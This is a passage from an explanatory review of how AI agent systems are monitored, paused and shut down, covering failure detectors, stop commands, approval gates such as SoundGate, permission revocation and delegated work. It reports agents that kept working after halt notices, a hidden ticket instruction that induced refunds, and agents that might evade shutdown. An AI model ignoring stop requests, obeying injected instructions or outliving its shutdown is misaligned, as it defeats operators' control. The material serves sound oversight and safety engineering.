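Skynet caught 89.4 per cent of 808 faulty or attacked runs from three benchmarks and raised false alerts on 0.89 per cent of normal runs. If 10 of a company's 1,000 daily workflows were faulty, these rates would give about nine true alerts and nine false ones. Skynet was weakest at detecting attacks hidden in the material an agent reads and some of the agents' own mistakes, because those runs looked the most normal. Re-scoring a run after each step took about 0.1 seconds on average at the slowest stage. The catch rate counts each run only once, so it doesn't show how much damage would occur before an alert.

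The results may also overstate how well Skynet detects faulty runs. The normal runs came from one collection and the faulty runs from others, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that using independent public datasets avoids bias, and they removed obvious clues such as text and length from the graph-based detectors they used for comparison. But several of those simpler detectors were also nearly perfect on two of the benchmarks, which suggests that the collections were easy to separate. A fairer test would take normal and faulty runs from the same system.

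Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, did this for individual actions. They had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles with known answers, which let them label every step automatically. They then tested 25 detectors, not including Skynet, on 17,180 actions, about 20 per cent of them faulty. Here are the best results by type of training:

| What the detector learned from | Best AUC |
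|---|---|
| No examples (a language model judging directly) | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| Some labelled faults (5%) | 0.80 |
| Fully labelled actions | 0.88 |

Detectors trained only on normal actions, as Skynet is on normal runs, were far from reliable here. A company may struggle to do better because it rarely has thousands of labelled errors from its own agents. Mistakes in planning the order of the puzzles were the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. In a chain of errors, detectors tended to miss the first more often than a similar error on its own and to catch the middle ones more easily. A monitor may therefore flag the payment agent and miss the research agent that made the first error.

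Detectors' performance also depended on which model ran the agents. The AUC of one detector based on a language model varied by almost 0.38. A company that upgrades its agents' model should therefore test its detector again, even if nothing else in the system changes.

### Matching monitoring to the risk

Monitoring every agent equally closely would be expensive. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) proposes using three factors to decide how closely to monitor each one. *Stakes* are how serious a failure would be, *reversibility* is how easily somebody could correct it, and *affordances* are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Agents with high stakes, irreversible actions and broad affordances need the most reliable detection. Because no single control catches every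 failure, the report recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

The report acknowledges that monitoring can take about as many resources as running the agents, which already takes a lot. Its lead author, Srikumar, writes with Nguyen that storing and processing every model call, tool call and message becomes impractical for a large deployment, and that the records are often spread across companies that don't share them. People must also review the alerts. In cyber security, where analysts can face thousands a day, 71 per cent of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce suitable records, so these may not exist at all.

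Checking in two stages can reduce the computation needed. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computation for classifiers that screen its models' output from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged. However, the second stage can't catch anything that the first lets through. If the light check misses 5 per cent of harmful actions and the intensive analysis misses 10 per cent of the rest, together they miss 14.5 per cent.

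Another objection is that companies should restrict agents' actions instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen support restrictions but argue that they work only against failures somebody has predicted. Measurements on MAADBench and AgentDojo suggest that detectors also miss many failures, so the case for restricting irreversible actions remains strong even where monitoring is affordable.

In the invoice example, the three factors would call for the closest monitoring of the payment agent and very little of the research agent. If the manufacturer rated each agent separately, it would leave the source of the wrong account number almost unwatched. It should instead rate each of the research agent's entries by the most serious action that depends on it, which means checking bank details closely and leaving most others unchecked.

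## What a stop command guarantees inside one run

A stop command from a detector or a person can either tell the agent to stop, which works only if the model complies, or prevent the agent's actions from taking effect, whatever the model does next. Operators often can't tell which of these a stop button does, and some stop buttons end the model's loop but leave a job that the model started running.

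### Asking the agent

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents obey a request to stop mid-task. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes with read-only commands. After the first or second command, they received a notice telling them to issue no further commands and report back. In some trials the notice was at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it, and in others it was a separate message in the conversation.

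| Model | Where the notice appeared | Agents that mentioned it | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (later test) | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (later test) | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first test, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice was in the conversation, they tended to finish the work and then mention the notice. Every agent completed the check when there was no notice, so Gemini stopped because of the notice.

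An agent's behaviour at the start of a job does not reliably predict what it will do later. GPT-4o-mini refused to begin in all 20 trials in which a login banner prohibited automated access, but it never stopped a job it had already started.

Reading the memory figures after a halt does no damage, so these rates are weak evidence about dangerous tasks. A model might be more careful with an £18,000 transfer, or more determined to finish it. Stopping also did no harm here, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. The models in the table are old by now. Ignoring orders in command output is also partly a virtue, since attackers hide instructions there.

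Even if a model always complies with a stop command, it only stops making new requests, which doesn't cancel a transfer already in the payment tool's queue.

Munirathinam also tested an interceptor in the harness, which scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. It stopped all 120 runs across six models because its design never gives the model another turn after the notice is found. When the decision was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were Gemini's. The tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show what happens to a job that is already running. An interceptor that reacts to text in tool results also lets anyone who can plant that text stop the agent, so it would be safer to send the halt to the harness directly.

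### Four clauses for a real stop

Khan turns what operators expect of stop controls into four clauses that can be tested at the commit point. No action under those controls may take effect while a run is paused for approval, after that action is rejected, more than once when a run resumes, or after a reported cancellation or timeout.

The clauses only rule things out. They don't require anyone to answer an approval request, and a system that never does anything satisfies all four.

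Khan wrote small test programs for six open-source frameworks and decided in advance what would count as a failure. The programs used no language model, because they tested what each framework does with a given plan.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resumption | Acts after a cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
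| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Offers no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Acts after the deadline, then reports the timeout |

Five of the frameworks offer approval before an action, and all five failed the approval test. They are four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. For most of the Python frameworks, the cancellation result depends on how a tool runs.

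### A rejection that arrives too late

Suppose the manufacturer's harness asks the finance manager to approve every transfer. In one reply, the payment agent requests both the £18,000 transfer and the message telling the supplier's agent that the money is on its way. The harness runs the two calls in parallel.

| Time | Transfer | Message to the supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | The harness starts the call | The harness starts the call |
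| 10:04:01 | The call reaches the approval request and waits | The message goes out |
| 10:04:02 | The manager sees that the run has paused | The supplier's agent reads the message |
| 10:05 | Still waiting | The supplier's agent releases the goods |
| 10:09 | The manager rejects the transfer | There is nothing left to stop |

The money stays in the manufacturer's account, but the goods have gone. The approval request suspended only its own branch of the work, and the harness let the other branch finish before showing anyone the request, so even an immediate rejection from a manager would have come too late. In a demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before Khan's script sent the rejection.

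Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause for approval. All 577 actions that were due in the same step as the approval request, on a parallel branch, still ran. The pause stopped all 331 parallel actions due in later steps and all 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. LangGraph designers can therefore prevent the failure by placing every action that depends on the approval after the request. In the example, the message should have waited for the transfer anyway.

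Khan notes that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole graph, not just one branch, and that a maintainer has filed an issue about the lack of a barrier across several approval requests. Khan offers this as a reply to framework developers who might object that nobody asked them to hold the message. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether each gap is a bug or a design choice, but an operator can misread the word "paused" in either case.

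### Work that repeats or carries on

The resumption failure occurs because LangGraph runs the interrupted function again from its first line after an approval, repeating anything the function did before the approval request. A function that pays a £2,000 deposit and then requests approval for the remaining £16,000 would pay the deposit twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid the repetition by saving completed work and reusing it when the run resumes.

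Cancellations fail for a different reason. A tool often runs on its own *thread*, a separate line of execution in the same program. Cancelling the run ends the part of the program that was waiting for the tool, and the caller sees a cancellation, but the thread keeps running and completes its action. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly returns control to the program, and the three frameworks that Khan tested with such tools cancelled them cleanly. In LangGraph.js even these tools finished, because JavaScript can't interrupt them.

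Timeouts have much the same problem, since the work may continue after the caller stops waiting. A caller who sees "timed out" and tries again could then make the same payment twice. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline and reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a sturdier engine for long jobs that have to survive crashes, and it solved only part of the problem. Temporal records completed actions and doesn't repeat them. But a parallel action still went ahead while the workflow waited for approval, and a job that had passed its deadline still finished. Cancelled jobs stopped only if they regularly checked in with Temporal. Temporal's documentation doesn't guarantee otherwise, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken guarantees.

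### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure happens only when a consequential action runs alongside an approval request. Khan first measured how often models request a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same reply. Across ten tasks written for the purpose, GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent.

Khan then took three tasks that were likely to produce such plans and connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow:

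| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| **Total** | **215 of 1,200** |

Every time a model produced the triggering plan, the action took effect during the pause. This was almost certain because Khan had put the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another. If the request had come directly before the action on the same branch, the action would have waited, as it did in the random workflows. The 215 failures therefore show how often these models produce the plan on tasks chosen to elicit it, in a workflow built to fail when they do, but not how often companies build such workflows.

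The plan was rare on ordinary benchmark tasks. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of shop and airline customer-service tasks written by other researchers. The models requested a consequential action in 71 replies, and none of those replies also requested a lookup. They usually looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. But GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions at once in 9 of the 52 replies where it requested any, so a person who approved or rejected one wouldn't have controlled the others.

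This caution is only a tendency, and it depends on the task. When a job needed two independent actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also trigger simultaneous requests. When a customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

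Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work and two concern cancellation. The other five concern parallel approval requests, but none describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that users may not notice when this happens, but it may also be rare. For now, the evidence for this harm comes from experiments.

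### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each consequential action may go ahead. A short piece of code around each tool sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool acts only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate checks each request in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
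2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the timeline above, SoundGate would hold both the message and the transfer if the manufacturer had marked both as needing approval. Lookups and other harmless work would continue. A cancelled tool could keep computing, but SoundGate would refuse the action at the end. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause, and it blocked every failure that Khan reproduced in the six frameworks.

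The key has to stay the same when the agent repeats an action. "Pay invoice 1042" works well, because a restarted function produces the same key. SoundGate can't detect a repeated payment if the harness generates a new key for every attempt. It also refuses the second of two different payments if they share a key.

SoundGate guarantees "at most once", which is weaker than "exactly once". If the payment agent's program crashes after SoundGate releases the transfer but before the program sends it, the supplier may never get paid. When the program restarts and asks again, SoundGate refuses the request as a duplicate, so the payment stays unsent unless somebody checks. Missing an £18,000 payment is probably better than making it twice, but a person or a separate program still needs to compare released payments with the bank statement.

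SoundGate's release also has to come just before the commit point, for the same reason as the check on revoked access. The transfer's commit point is when the payment tool's queue hands it to the bank.

### Verification, cost and conditions

Khan checked SoundGate's rules more thoroughly than is usual for this kind of software. Mathematical proofs cover a model of the rules for any number of runs and actions, and a search through about 75 million states of a smaller version found no violation. Neither covers the program itself, so Khan also ran 12 million random operations through both the model and the program, and the results always matched. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the operating system, the network code or the programming language's standard library.

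In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 consequential actions and typically delayed each by about one millisecond, while a typical conversation took more than half a minute. If its decisions have to survive a crash, SoundGate writes them to disk first, which takes roughly 10 milliseconds. If SoundGate is down, the tools won't act, so a company that relies on it can't make payments during an outage.

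All these results depend on complete mediation, which means that every tool action must go through SoundGate. A tool that bypasses it can act regardless of SoundGate's decisions. The code around each tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but Khan considers finding every tool that needs it the main work of adopting SoundGate. To catch omissions, Khan used Linux's network controls to block a tool's connections to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Actions that work through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

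Khan is an independent researcher, and the study is a preprint. The findings about the frameworks are easier to trust than most single-author results because the test programs are short, need no language model and produce the same result every time. But the findings apply to particular versions of the frameworks, and an update could change any of these results.

Framework developers have begun to fix some of the underlying problems. Khan says that they merged a partial fix for repeated approval requests and closed three bugs involving parallel requests in January 2026, but that the maintainer's issue about a general barrier was still open in July. Khan also reported to LangGraph's developers that a crash while the framework is saving its state can make it repeat an action on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the repetition, and contributors have proposed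 three fixes.

### What a stop button should do

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* looks at the same problem from the user's side, listing what should happen after somebody presses Stop. Its author tested the requirements on their own private harness, Crewroom. The last row comes from the paper's separate rules for timeouts.

| Requirement | Result in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| No new tool starts, and the harness sends the model no new request | Passed |
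| The harness withdraws open approval requests | Passed |
| Helper agents stop and say who stopped them | Passed |
| The model later receives only true information about what happened | Failed |
| The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct code | Failed |
| A command that exceeds its timeout ends, or the harness tracks it until it does | Failed |

In three attempts, the author pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Each time, Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished, and Crewroom then exited with the code for success. In a single timeout test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished.

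All of this is consistent with the first requirement, because no new tool started. That requirement covers what begins after a stop, while Khan's cancellation clause covers what takes effect after it. Crewroom met the first and failed the second. The false report may do more harm than the delay, because a model that reads "aborted before completion" has good reason to run the command again. If the command was a transfer to a supplier, the supplier gets paid twice.

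A stop command must also withdraw pending approval requests. If the finance manager presses Stop while a request is still on a colleague's screen, a later click on "Allow" must not start the transfer. Crewroom passed this test. The harness also has to report the request to the model as withdrawn. If it reports "denied", the model may respond as if someone had objected to the payment, when nobody had decided.

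Killing Crewroom outright worked better than pressing Stop. In all three attempts, the running command ended when the program did. After a restart, Crewroom sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before repeating the command. The result may not hold for other tools, since in 15 of 88 test runs some processes started by tools were still running one second after Crewroom exited. But a harness should record "outcome unknown" whenever it can't confirm that a job has ended. In the invoice example, that record would prompt somebody to check the payment tool's queue.

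## Stopping work that has been delegated to other agents

By the time anyone stops the planner in the invoice example, two other agents have its instructions and the payment tool has queued a transfer. Revoking the planner's permissions isn't enough to reach *quiescence*, the state the manufacturer wants, in which no agent, queued message or started job belonging to the stopped work can still produce an effect.

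### What outlives the planner's authority

Suppose the finance manager revokes the planner's access at 10:05. The planner can no longer read invoices or assign work, but plenty is left over:

| Still there at 10:05 | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The payment agent, with a token of its own issued at 10:01 | Submit more transfers until the token expires or somebody revokes it |
| The £18,000 transfer in the payment tool's queue | Reach the bank at 10:10 |
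| A message from the planner that the research agent hasn't read yet | Start a new search |
| A timer that the planner set for 11:00, to resubmit failed transfers | Start another payment |

A gate that recalculates authority along the delegation chain, as in the five-plane architecture, would refuse the payment agent's next request once the revocation reached the gate. It wouldn't affect the transfer, which had already passed its check at 10:04.

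Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, distinguishes two guarantees that the word "revoked" can imply. One is that nobody can obtain new authorisations. The other, *effect closure*, is that no earlier authorisation can still lead to an effect the company would reject. In a test on Kafka, a widely used message system, Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after its permission check and waited until every server had applied the removal of that permission. When the request resumed, it still wrote its record. Effect closure is a weaker condition than quiescence, because work may continue if every possible outcome is acceptable. For example, a transfer that the payment tool will send only to last year's account number could safely stay in the queue.

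Revocation may also only postpone work. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across devices, the researchers queued six commands for a phone app and then invalidated its token. None ran while the token was invalid, but all six ran after somebody paired the app again. Those commands were set to expire after two minutes. If queued commands never expired, restoring access the next morning could restart a job that somebody had stopped the night before.

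### Detecting that the work has ended

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models. They needed a way to tell when a computation spread across many machines had ended, meaning that every machine was idle and no message between them was in transit. Mattern's *Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (1987) is a classic treatment of how to establish this.

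A controller can't confirm that all work has stopped by checking each agent in turn, because an idle agent may be given new work after it is checked. Suppose the controller finds the payment agent idle at 10:03:00. At 10:03:01 the planner sends the payment agent an assignment and finishes. At 10:03:02 the controller finds the planner idle too, but the payment agent starts work a second later. Mattern's methods deal with this by counting messages. If the agents have sent more messages than they have received, at least one is still in transit. The controller has to count twice and get the same matching totals both times, because agents report at different moments and a single pair of totals can match by accident.

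Another classical method uses credit. The controller gives the first agent one unit. An agent that delegates a task sends part of its credit with it, and an agent that finishes returns what it has left to the controller. Nobody can create or destroy credit, so as long as the controller has less than 1, some agent or message has the rest. Suppose each agent passes on half of its credit, and the payment agent starts a helper to match the transfer with the invoice:

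| Step | Planner | Research agent | Payment agent | Helper | Back at the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner receives the job | 1 | | | | 0 |
| It delegates the research | 1/2 | 1/2 | | | 0 |
| It delegates the payment | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | | 0 |
| The payment agent starts the helper | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| The planner and the research agent finish | | | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| The payment agent finishes | | | | 1/8 | 7/8 |
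| The helper finishes | | | | | 1 |

Suppose the helper's machine loses its connection before the last step. The controller's total stays at 7/8. The helper may have crashed, or it may still be running with a token that can pay suppliers, and the controller can't tell which. If the controller stops waiting for the missing eighth after ten minutes, it is only guessing that the helper has stopped. With a list of who received each share, the operator at least knows which agent to look for.

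The shares of credit also get small quickly. An agent that gives away half of its remaining credit 54 times is left with 2⁻⁵⁴. A program using ordinary floating-point numbers may then round 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ up to 1 and announce too early that the work has ended. Storing the exponents as whole numbers avoids this.

A more serious problem is that only agents take part in the credit scheme. If the payment agent returns its credit as soon as the payment tool answers "queued", the controller's total can reach 1 at 10:05, five minutes before the money leaves. The queue entry therefore needs its own share of credit, which the tool returns only once it has handed over or deleted the transfer. The 11:00 timer needs a share too, because the classical methods assume that only a message can wake an idle machine.

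### Retiring authority at its root

This gap is the starting point for Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. All the agents may be idle while a timer can still act, and a busy agent may be working for somebody else. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether the authority behind one job can still cause a new effect anywhere. They call the source of that authority the *root*. In the invoice example, it is the finance manager's instruction to pay the supplier. Each root has a version number, or *epoch*, and a shutdown retires one epoch:

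1. A central ledger retires epoch 7, say, and moves on to epoch 8. Nobody can issue or extend authority under epoch 7 any more. The ledger also freezes a list of the services, tools and messages in transit that the shutdown has to cover.
2. The software finds everything that still relies on epoch 7, including agents, tokens, queue entries and timers.
3. Every tool that can produce an effect installs a *fence*, which rejects any later attempt that relies on epoch 7.
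4. Every item on the list must come to a recorded end. A message, for example, must end in acceptance by a listed recipient, rejection at a fence or expiry.
5. Each tool or service signs a report.
6. A verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The root goes from *active* to *draining* to *quiescent*. An item can be open, closed, terminated, committed before the fence, moved to another root, or unknown. The verdict is "not quiescent" if the verifier finds something that can still act. If evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", and it can't change to "quiescent" just because time has passed without a report.

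The time at which the payment tool installs its fence decides what happens to the £18,000:

| The payment tool's fence | The transfer | Verdict, if everything else has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at 10:06, with a check at the handover to the bank | The tool rejects it at 10:10 | Quiescent |
| Installed at 10:11 | The bank already has it, and the tool records this in a signed receipt | Quiescent |
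| Unknown, because the tool doesn't answer | Unknown | Indeterminate |

In the second row, the manufacturer gets a valid certificate but has still lost its money. A transfer can also go out after the verifier has issued the certificate, because Zhu and Wang count an action as committed at the tool's last decision about whether to permit it. If the payment tool makes that decision at 10:04 and never checks again, the transfer counts as committed before a fence installed at 10:06, even if it doesn't go out until 10:10. As with SoundGate, the last check therefore has to come at the handover to the bank.

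The protocol can let work continue if it has another valid source of authority. Suppose the payment agent also has to pay a bank fee, which either the finance manager or the treasurer may authorise. When the manager's epoch ends, the agent can switch that task to the treasurer's current authority, in one indivisible step and without changing or widening the task. If the fee needs both approvals, the task can't continue. An agent can't avoid the shutdown by relabelling its work, because each item records which authority it actually used.

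Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate is never false, given nine assumptions. It certifies that no listed tool will accept a new action under the retired epoch after its fence, and that every relevant earlier acceptance has a receipt. The assumptions are demanding. The list of tools and routes must be complete, every effect must pass through a fence, each item must correctly record its authority, every message needs a unique identifier, and the records must survive crashes. A certificate is guaranteed to arrive only under two more assumptions, chiefly that every service eventually answers. The paper also proves that, as with the unreachable helper, no verifier can always give a correct yes or no about a service that offers neither a fence nor a full account of its pending work.

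The practical evidence is thin. Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local ledger, with no outside services. A late effect got through in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and in the one case that retired the epoch without a fence. With a fence, the tool rejected the same kind of effect in all four cases, including one after a restart. A separately written checker produced the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 falsified records. Zhu and Wang don't say how long a shutdown takes, but it takes at least as long as the slowest listed tool needs to install its fence and report back.

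There is some evidence from real software that fences work. In a test deployment of Kafka, Santos-Grueiro added a gate that blocks new use of a revoked permission and reports completion only after earlier requests have finished. The gate closed the gap for ordinary writes without blocking unrelated requests.

### Messages that must arrive and permissions that lapse

A fence works only if the revocation reaches it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up an identity server that sent revocations to two receivers, each in charge of four gateways. They then cut the second receiver off from its gateways. It still confirmed and stored the revocation, so the revocation looked complete from the sender's side. But its four gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of those 112 changed a file or a database. The result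 was identical in 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The proportion of calls let through reflects only how the researchers divided them among the gateways, and the test doesn't show how often such a break happens in practice.

Liu and colleagues also tested this with a live agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When it didn't, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. They propose declaring a revocation complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed that it is blocking and a separate check has found no effects over a fixed period. In their eight test cases, declaring a revocation complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false all-clears, and relying on the gateways' confirmations alone gave five.

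A company can instead issue short-lived permissions that lapse unless it renews them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties an agent's credential to regular signed proofs that its parent is still running. A gate checks these proofs with a stored public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to connect to a central authority. According to Deochake, revocation that depends on such a connection can leave "zombie agents" working for minutes to hours after a shutdown.

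The difference matters most when the network fails between the manufacturer's central system and a gate that can still reach the bank. Suppose a permission lasts for *T*, and the gate's clock may be slow by *ε*. In the worst case, the manufacturer decides to stop the agent immediately after renewing its permission, so the gate accepts requests for up to

*T + ε*

With a revocation message, suppose the outage lasts for *C*, the sender retries every *r*, and delivery and installation take *d*. The gate then accepts requests for up to

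*C + r + d*

Here are the results with *T* = 60 seconds, *ε* = 2 seconds, *r* = 10 seconds and *d* = 1 second:

| Network | Lapsing permission | Revocation message |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 62 seconds | 1 second |
| Cut for three hours | 62 seconds | 3 hours and 11 seconds |
| Cut for good | 62 seconds | No limit |

Both figures are for the last accepted request. If a transfer then waits six minutes in the queue and nobody checks it again, the last effect comes six minutes later. Using both methods makes sense because messages are faster when they get through, and expiry still sets a limit if they don't.

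Delegation can extend the limit to three minutes if the planner can renew the payment agent's permission for a full minute at any time before the planner's own permission expires, and the payment agent can do the same for its helper. The manufacturer can keep the limit at one minute by never letting a permission outlast the one it came from. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that the limit also depends on timing and on the safety of the keys. Someone who stole the parent's signing key could keep producing proofs, and the permission would never lapse.

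Because permissions expire, outages can stop legitimate work too. If the manufacturer renews a permission every 20 seconds, it may have only 40 seconds left when the network fails, so any longer outage can interrupt legitimate payments. Permissions that last an hour would survive nearly all outages, but a rogue agent could then keep working for an hour.

### When stopping an agent starts something

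Many systems restart work that seems to have failed. A message queue may pass a task to another worker if the first one never confirms it. Suppose the manufacturer has a watchdog that expects a signal from the payment agent every minute and starts a replacement after five minutes without one. If somebody kills the payment agent at 10:05, a new one starts at 10:10 with the same assignment, reads the wrong account number in the notes file and submits another transfer.

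Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends disabling any job that could restart an agent before stopping the agent. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over first. Lu writes about agents under test, which may find unexpected ways to keep going, but an ordinary watchdog causes the same problem. The shutdown also has to cover saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. This requires a record of everything the agents started or delegated, which they can't alter. If the record is incomplete, operators may have to interrupt unrelated tasks as well.

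Finding all these jobs takes time, and the agents keep working meanwhile. Combining Lu's advice with a fence gives the manufacturer a reasonable order:

1. Fence the payment tool and outgoing messages so that the old work can't produce new effects.
2. Disable the watchdog, the 11:00 timer and any automatic retries.
3. Start a trusted replacement if other suppliers still need paying.
4. Stop the agents, delete their queue entries and revoke their tokens.
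5. Have a separate program look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

The fence must not block the payment agent's regular signal, or the first step will set off the watchdog. Even if that happens, a replacement that relies on the retired authority can't do harm at the payment tool. Lu adds that in an emergency the final check should follow the shutdown and never delay it. The article proposes a design and reports no tests of it.

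Expiring permissions need similar care. If the network fails, a watchdog may wrongly conclude that a payment agent has stopped and start a second one, so that both pay the same invoices. With the figures above, the watchdog should wait at least 62 seconds after the last renewal before giving the replacement permission to pay.

### Across company boundaries

So far, the manufacturer has controlled every agent it wants to stop. Suppose instead that its planner and its purchasing agent both use a logistics company's freight agent, which delegates paperwork to a customs agent at a third company. If the manufacturer withdraws the planner's delegation, the freight agent still has a valid assignment from the purchasing agent, so stopping everything downstream of the planner would cancel legitimate deliveries.

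Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority. (Liu and Yu also worked on the gateway experiment.) They treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted roots. An agent keeps its authority if at least one unbroken path still leads to it. If *reach(G)* is the set of agents that have such a path, and *R* is the set of withdrawn delegations, the agents that lose authority are

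*reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)*

where the backslash means "without". Withdrawing only the planner's delegation removes nobody. Withdrawing the purchasing agent's as well removes both the freight agent and the customs agent. Software must calculate such withdrawals together. If it assesses each one separately against the original graph, it finds another valid path both times and stops nobody. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

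Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built in the framework LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved the agent, and stopping everything downstream always removed it. A method with access to only one company's agents failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a boundary. VERA's perfect score is expected because its own rule defines the right answer. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained a shared agent, although the researchers designed these workflows themselves. The rule also assumes that any one valid path of authority is enough, so tasks that need several approvals require a different calculation.

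VERA allows a company to check the result from signed records, without asking a central service. The company that delegates signs the delegation, and the company that receives it signs a complete list of the delegations each agent has accepted. This is how far the evidence goes for the manufacturer:

| Question | Can the manufacturer check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the right company withdraw this delegation? | Yes, by its signature |
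| Did somebody conceal another delegation that keeps the agent authorised? | Yes, against the signed list |
| Did somebody substitute an older record of revocations? | Yes, if the manufacturer has already seen a newer one |
| Is there a revocation that hasn't arrived yet? | No |
| Has the other company signed contradictory records? | No, it must trust the company |
| Has the agent actually stopped? | No, the records cover only its authority |

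Checking takes about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000, but only when a new batch of revocations arrives. Between batches, a gate uses old information. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate of actions by the sum of the records' lifetime and the delivery delay. At one action every two seconds, with records that last 60 seconds and take 10 seconds to arrive, an agent could perform 35 actions after losing its authority.

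None of this can take back information that another company has already received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about revocation in general. In the invoice example, the supplier's agent releases the goods because of a message, but its authority to release them comes from the supplier, so even a perfect revocation of the planner's authority doesn't affect that authority.

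## Cutting off only the affected part of a system

Withdrawing an agent's authority does nothing about wrong information that other agents have already read and can act on with valid authority of their own. Suppose a detector flags the research agent's entry in the notes file at 10:06. The payment agent read the entry two minutes earlier, and the £18,000 transfer is waiting in the payment tool's queue with ten correct transfers to other suppliers. The manufacturer could respond in four ways:

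| Response at 10:06 | The £18,000 and the goods | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the research agent | The money leaves at 10:10 and the goods soon after | Only the research stops |
| Stop all three agents and empty the queue | Both are safe | Everything stops, including the ten correct transfers |
| Block every outside action | Both are safe | No supplier gets paid, and the agents keep working with the wrong number |
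| Stop only what the entry has reached | Both are safe | The ten correct transfers go out |

For the last response, the manufacturer has four minutes to find out who has read the entry and what they did with it.

### What a circuit breaker misses

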